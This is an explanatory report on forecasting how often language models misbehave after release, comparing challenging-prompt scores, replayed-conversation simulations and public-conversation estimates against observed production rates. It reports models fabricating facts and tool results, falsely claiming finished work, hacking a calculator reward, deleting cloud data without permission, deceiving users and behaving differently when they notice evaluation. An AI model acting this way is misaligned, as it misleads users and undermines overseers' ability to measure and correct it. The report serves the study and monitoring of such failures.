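Jones and colleagues tested this on requests, written by a version of Claude, for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer instead of all harmful answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest failure rate among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all their sample sizes. A forecast of one in 3,000 is within a factor of ten if the true rate is between one in 30,000 and one in 300.

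The highest failure rate of any single query is a poor guide to the average rate. If the riskiest of 100,000 queries fails one time in 3,000, the average could be equally high if all the queries are that risky, or 100,000 times lower if the others never fail. Jones and colleagues also forecast aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when a model answers each of n queries once. For a rare failure, the expected number of failures is close to −ln(1 − aggregate risk), and dividing it by n gives the average rate. An aggregate risk of 63% over 100,000 queries corresponds to an average of about one failure per 100,000 queries.

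The forecasts assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this and did not study what happens when the distributions differ. They hope that past queries will often represent future ones, but they note that attackers may adapt to the model. A forecast made from adversarial prompts therefore applies to a larger batch of similar prompts, not to ordinary traffic.

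An evaluator who has measured how often prompts like those in the test occur in real traffic can still connect such a forecast to ordinary use. If they make up 0.1% of traffic, 90 million user queries contain about 90,000 of them, so a forecast for 90,000 test queries applies to those 90 million. This works only if the test prompts represent the adversarial prompts that users send.

Sampling ordinary traffic from the start removes that condition but can miss rare, dangerous queries. If a dangerous trigger occurs in one of 10,000 queries, a sample of 1,000 will miss it about 90% of the time. When that happens, the ten riskiest queries in the sample come from milder contexts, and the line fitted to them contains no information about the trigger.

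Angell and colleagues made a related forecast with their own estimates of m(x). They measured the share F of evaluation queries with a failure rate at or below some threshold, which gives a probability of 1 − Fⁿ that at least one of n new queries has a failure rate above it. The forecasts fitted well when the researchers randomly split 7,725 reworded harmful requests into 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment. A random split gives both sets the same distribution, so the result doesn't show how well the forecast would hold for requests from real users.

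## Comparing converted test rates with rates observed after release

To check a converted rate, an evaluator needs to know how often the model actually failed in use, which developers rarely publish. Williams and colleagues measured this for four OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. For nine kinds of disallowed content, they list the failure rate on challenging prompts beside the failure rate in ChatGPT. These are the figures for GPT-5.1:

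| Category | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 ChatGPT turns | Test rate divided by ChatGPT rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 7.2% | 5.5 | About 1,300 |
| Violence | 14.5% | 11.3 | About 1,300 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 8.7% | 9.4 | About 930 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 16.3% | 23.6 | About 690 |
| Harassment | 29.4% | 70.4 | About 420 |
| Hate | 15.9% | 38.0 | About 420 |
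| Violent wrongdoing | 4.1% | 19.7 | About 210 |
| Other sexual content | 6.6% | 53.0 | About 125 |
| Extremism | 0% | 2.0 | 0 |

No single conversion factor fits every category. Dividing the test rates by 420 matches the observed rate for harassment and hate, but gives three times the observed rate for violence and less than a third of the observed rate for sexual content. No factor works for extremism, because its test rate was zero and its observed rate was 2.0 failures per 100,000 turns.

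The factor for a single category also changes from model to model. GPT-5 failed on 11.7% of the challenging prompts about hate and in 11.4 of every 100,000 turns after release, a factor of about 1,000. GPT-5.2 failed on 2.1% of the prompts. Dividing that by GPT-5's factor gives a predicted rate of about 2 failures per 100,000 turns, but the observed rate was 17.8.

### A line fitted through earlier models

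A fitted curve can allow for a ratio that changes with the score. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the two rates:

log(production rate) = α × log(test rate) + β

If α is 1, the production rate is the test rate times a constant. If α is one half, a model with four times another's test rate has twice its production rate. Each line was fitted to only three points, one each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Because zero has no logarithm, the researchers added half a failure and half a pass to every count before calculating its rate.

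They then put GPT-5.4's test scores into the nine lines to estimate its production rates. Seven of the estimates were within about a factor of two of the rates later observed, though one of these, for sexual content, wrongly predicted that the rate would fall. The other two estimates, for non-violent wrongdoing and extremism, were far too low.

For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 failed on none of the challenging prompts. The added half-failure gave it a test rate of roughly 0.16%, which the line converted to 0.7 failures per 100,000 turns, compared with an observed rate of 11.4. The estimate was also very sensitive to chance, since a single failure on the test would have made it about 2.4 times as high.

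For sexual content, the fitted line slopes downward. Of the three earlier models, GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate on the test and the highest in production. GPT-5.4 failed more often on the test than GPT-5.2 (6.7% against 3.9%), so the line predicted a lower production rate than GPT-5.2's (53.9 against 88.7), but the observed rate was higher, at 110.2. The line for violent wrongdoing also slopes downward, but its estimate for GPT-5.4 was only 1.5 times too high.

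For extremism, all three earlier models had scored 0%, so their scores contained almost no information about production. The line gave 0.1 failures per 100,000 turns, but the observed rate was 4.6.

### Replaying conversations with the new model

Instead of converting a test score, Williams and colleagues propose running the new model on a representative sample of old conversations. They call this deployment simulation, and it has five steps:

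1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the previous model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close to the real product as possible.
3. Run an automated audit over the replies to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix a grading prompt for every category and count the failures. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
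5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model, and compare the rates.

In the notation used earlier, the simulation estimates Σ P_old(x) m_new(x), where P_old is the previous model's traffic, while the target is Σ P_new(x) m_new(x). Because the sample comes from traffic, every conversation has the same weight, and the evaluator doesn't need conversion factors or trigger prevalences. The forecast still depends on the new traffic resembling the old, and on the model behaving the same way in the replay as in the product.

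The simulation covers one reply at a time. The earlier replies in each conversation come from the old model, and the user never reacts to the new model's reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

To forecast GPT-5.4's behavior, Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from a sample of about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations. They compared the results with about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations from the second and third weeks after release. They tracked 11 categories of disallowed content and nine of other behaviors, mostly forms of deception. They also made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

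### Forecasts and outcomes for GPT-5.4

The simplest possible forecast is that the new model will fail as often as the old one. These are the results for the nine categories that have a challenging-prompt score, in failures per 100,000 turns:

| Category | Observed | Simulation | Converted test rate | GPT-5.2's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
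| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

The median error was a factor of 1.9 for the converted test rates, 1.5 for the simulation and 1.4 for GPT-5.2's rates. The converted rates also had by far the largest errors, a factor of 16 for non-violent wrongdoing and more than 30 for extremism. The simulation's largest error in these categories was a factor of 3.5, for extremism, where the forecast was based on only about two failures.

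The simulation's forecasts scored better than assuming no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but slightly worse on average. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by its negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the observed number of failures would be if the forecast were right.

This average depends heavily on a few common behaviors. For fabricated facts, the simulation forecast 127 per 100,000 turns and GPT-5.2's rate was 268, while the observed rate was 322. For misstated or invented tool results, the simulation forecast 198 and GPT-5.2's rate was 65, while the observed rate was 207. If fabricated facts were excluded, the simulation would have a better average than GPT-5.2's rates.

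Predicting that a rate will stay at GPT-5.2's level works well when the rate changes little. The simulation came closer to the observed rate than this prediction did in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in three of the other nine. Developers can't use this pattern to choose between the methods because they don't know before release which rates will change.

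Williams and colleagues also tested whether the methods could predict if a rate would rise or fall. Across three successive releases, 13 of the changes in disallowed content rates were by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of these and the challenging prompts for seven. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremism, where every model scored 0% and the prompts therefore predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the challenging prompts in seven, a small difference for so few cases. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the challenging prompts nine times, so neither did much better than chance.

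The forecasts for all three releases had a correlation of 0.91 with the observed rates on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it may seem, because some behaviors are a hundred times as common as others whichever model people use. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation with the observed rates, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates.

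### Corrections after the outcomes were known

Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and statistical tests in advance, but they changed the analysis twice. The table gives the p-value at each stage, which is the probability that the simulation would show an advantage at least as large as the one observed if it were really no better than the alternative.

| Forecasts | Simulation against GPT-5.2's rates | Simulation against converted test rates |
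|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised after release, before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

After the release, the researchers made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, 2026, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. These forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release the model. The original forecasts could have informed it, but they were not significantly better than either alternative.

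After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes that both favored the simulation. A programming error had weakened the converted test rates. They had also entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was. They report only the corrected analysis in the main text and don't treat the final p-value of 0.047 as confirmation.

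### Sources of error in the simulation

To find out why the forecasts missed, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. In this replay the model and the traffic are both the real ones, so apart from chance, any remaining error comes from the environment. The total error is then a product:

forecast / observed rate = (rate on old traffic / rate on new traffic) × (rate on new traffic / observed rate)

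Both rates in the first factor come from simulations with GPT-5.4, so this factor measures the effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations. The second factor measures the difference between the simulated environment and the product. The two factors can cancel out, so if old traffic doubles the estimate and the simulated environment halves it, the forecast is exactly right.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns, but the observed rate was 35.2. Old traffic accounted for at most a factor of 2.5 in any category, so the environment must have made this prediction at least eight times too low. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a better prediction. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the production system, a problem they say they have since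 fixed.

The comparison can't detect errors that affect the forecast and observed rates equally. Both rates exclude traffic from business accounts, the API, employees and Codex, so even a perfect match would not show that the method works for a company that builds its own product on the model. Both rates depend on the same graders, so any failures the graders miss would lower both and leave the apparent accuracy unchanged.

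OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, also reports that the simulation cannot measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Its largest errors can be roughly ten times its median error.

Unlike a converted test score, the simulation can reveal misbehavior that nobody thought to test for. In retrospect, the automated audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misbehavior would occur in more than 2.86 of every 100,000 turns, and their audit of real conversations found none. A behavior occurring at that rate would appear about 20 times in their sample of 700,000. The conclusion assumes that the audit notices any behavior appearing at least ten times, and the only evidence for this is that it caught one fairly common behavior.

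### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators don't have ChatGPT's logs, but they can replay WildChat conversations, though the average error is larger (a factor of 2.44 instead of 1.75). Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The results correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

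Sheahan and Carroll added two models, GPT-5 and o3, and found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the ChatGPT rate. An estimate of 10 failures per 100,000 turns therefore suggests a ChatGPT rate between about 1 and 110 per 100,000. The estimates are precise enough to separate common failures from rare ones, because the rates of different behaviors span four orders of magnitude, but not to show whether a new model is slightly better than the old one.

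WildChat works worst for behaviors involving agents and tools. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in six such categories, including invented tool results and false claims of finished work, were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few extreme misses may account for much of this gap, since the average error across all misalignment categories was only 3.6. WildChat's conversations are short and contain little tool use, but GPT-5.1 still showed calculator hacking on them at about the rate seen in production.

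Outsiders also usually can't read a model's hidden reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge deception. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the average WildChat error for misalignment rose from 2.5 to 3.1 without this reasoning, a difference that could be due to chance. But Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for one behavior, concealing uncertainty.

They also sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, a tool that simulates users in scenarios meant to provoke misbehavior. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. An adversarial test can therefore rank models much as ordinary prompts do, even when its failure rates are far from those in natural traffic.

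Sheahan and Carroll suggest two explanations. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also matters in high-stakes situations, or Petri's scores may mostly reflect ordinary failures such as unclear refusals and invented facts. Their judge may also favor OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. Nobody has compared the WildChat rates for other companies' models with the rates in those models' real traffic.

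### Relative changes between models

A test that greatly exaggerates how often a model fails can still measure how much the model has improved. If a new model's conditional rate is k times the old model's in every context, so that m_new(x) = k × m_old(x), then the raw rate and the natural rate both change by the factor k, whatever the mix of prompts. If the improvement differs between contexts, the two rates can change by different factors.

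OpenAI's figures on sycophancy come close to the simple case. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores on a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke a bad reply. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's non-reasoning model scored 0.052, which is 64% lower. In early A/B tests of the same two models, sycophancy was 69% lower with GPT-5 for free users and 75% lower for paid users.

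OpenAI doesn't report how common sycophancy was in the A/B tests, so readers can't use these figures to convert 0.052 into a natural rate. The changes may have matched so well because OpenAI trained GPT-5 against sycophancy on conversations representative of production, and the test messages also resembled production. The A/B tests also compared the models over the same period, which avoids most of the error from changes in traffic. OpenAI calls these measurements preliminary.

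The same document contains a less close match for deception. GPT-5's reasoning model misled users less often than its predecessor, o3, in three tests, and a monitor also flagged fewer of its replies in conversations representative of real use:

| Setting | o3 | GPT-5 | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% | 2.8 |
| Web research with broken tools | 61% | 11% | 5.5 |
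| Questions about missing images | 87% | 9% | 9.7 |
| Representative conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% | 2.3 |

The improvement appeared in every setting but was smallest in the representative conversations. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to admit failure when a coding task was infeasible, a tool was broken, or an image or other input was missing. The tests covered these situations, where the training had probably helped most.

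Failure rates on challenging prompts can change by a different amount than production rates, and even in the opposite direction. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the failure rate on challenging prompts about hate fell by 87%, while the production rate fell by 53%. For sexual content, the failure rate on challenging prompts fell by 41%, but the production rate rose by 67%.

Relative changes can also help correct a biased simulation. When Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.2, they estimated a harassment rate of 37.6 per 100,000 turns, although the production rate was 56.0. Their forecast of 36.5 for GPT-5.4 was too low as well. An evaluator who trusts only the ratio of the two simulations would multiply it by GPT-5.2's production rate:

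56.0 × 36.5 / 37.6 = 54.4

The corrected rate is closer to the observed 63.4. Across all nine categories with a challenging-prompt score, the correction gives a median error of 1.25, compared with 1.5 for the simulation alone and 1.4 for GPT-5.2's rates. But nine categories is a small sample, and a fair test would require registering the calculation before a release.

### Challenging and representative prompts in system cards

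Since GPT-5.4, OpenAI has published scores on challenging prompts and forecasts of failure rates in the same document. The forecasts in GPT-5.4's system card come from a simulation with GPT-5.2's conversations. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the challenging prompts for non-violent wrongdoing, so someone who read only those scores might think that OpenAI had eliminated the problem. The simulation's forecast was 10.1 failures per 100,000 turns, close to the observed rate of 11.4.

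The card reports its forecasts as percentages of safe replies, which makes the differences hard to see. For harassment, the forecasts are 99.9441% for GPT-5.2 and 99.9534% for GPT-5.4. These equal 55.9 and 46.6 failures per 100,000 turns, a predicted fall of 17%.

OpenAI expected the real rates to be lower than the forecasts, because the product has safeguards besides the model's own training. However, Williams and colleagues later observed rates higher than the forecasts in 10 of 11 categories. For sexual content, the card's forecast was 47.1 and the observed rate was 110.2. Some of this difference may come from changes in measurement, since the sexual content rate reported for GPT-5.2 also differs, from 59.5 in the card to 88.7 in the later study.

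OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) again gives both kinds of results and says the simulation is experimental and has sometimes significant biases. It also shows why conversion factors go out of date. GPT-5.1's failure rate on the challenging prompts about non-violent wrongdoing was 16.3% in the previous card but is 1.0% in this one. OpenAI gives no specific reason for the change, though it warns that scores may vary slightly because it retests the latest versions of older models. Dividing each failure rate by GPT-5.1's production rate of 23.6 per 100,000 turns gives a conversion factor of about 690 from the previous card and about 42 from this one.

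Scores on challenging prompts can also be wrong because the grader marks permitted answers as unsafe. GPT-5.5 appeared to give unsafe answers to 13.2% of the prompts about hate, but OpenAI found that the score was due to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. A forecast made by multiplying this score by a conversion factor would have counted permitted translations as misbehavior.

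By July 2026, OpenAI had changed how it uses the simulation. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company replays the same GPT-5.5 conversations with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, and forecasts the relative change. This removes biases that affect both simulations equally. The two kinds of prompts gave different pictures:

| Category | GPT-5.5 on challenging prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol on challenging prompts | Change forecast by the simulation |
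|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 20.0% | 29.2% | No significant change |
| Sexual content | 5.6% | 5.2% | Up by 40% |

The significance test is lenient because it has a 10% risk of a false alarm in each category and is not corrected for the number of categories.

OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own traffic and compared the resulting rates with those in production. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. These figures measure how realistic the simulated environment is, but they exclude the error from using an older model's traffic. OpenAI didn't check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because changes to the simulation had made a fair comparison with production rates impossible.

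The harassment forecasts suggest how much those changes mattered. OpenAI forecast about 56 violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5 and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the direct comparison of the two models found no significant change in harassment. Most of this more than sixfold drop therefore probably comes from the measurement, and comparing the two cards would overstate the new model's improvement.

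For coding agents, OpenAI replays its employees' tasks and has a model simulate the tools. Using this method, it forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored the model's actual use inside the company, it saw increases similar in size to those it had forecast. This supports the forecast of the relative change, although OpenAI warns that the results apply less directly to customers, who use the agents differently.

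OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) lists results for challenging prompts without a ChatGPT forecast, but it includes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Monitors flagged severe misbehavior in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%), a reduction by a factor of 2.1. In tests chosen to provoke dishonesty, misleading reports on coding tasks fell by a factor of four, and failures to mention a broken search tool fell by a factor of ten. Astra mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% of the original traffic, so some of its good behavior in the simulation might not carry over to real work. Among the simulated tasks where neither model mentioned an evaluation, severe misbehavior fell by about the same factor as it did overall.

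OpenAI supplied the models, traffic and graders for all these comparisons with production. A forecasting error measured in ChatGPT may not apply to a product with different users and tools, so other developers would need to repeat the comparisons on their own traffic. Williams and colleagues encourage other labs to measure how well public conversations predict their own models' failure rates, which would give outside evaluators a known margin of error for each company.
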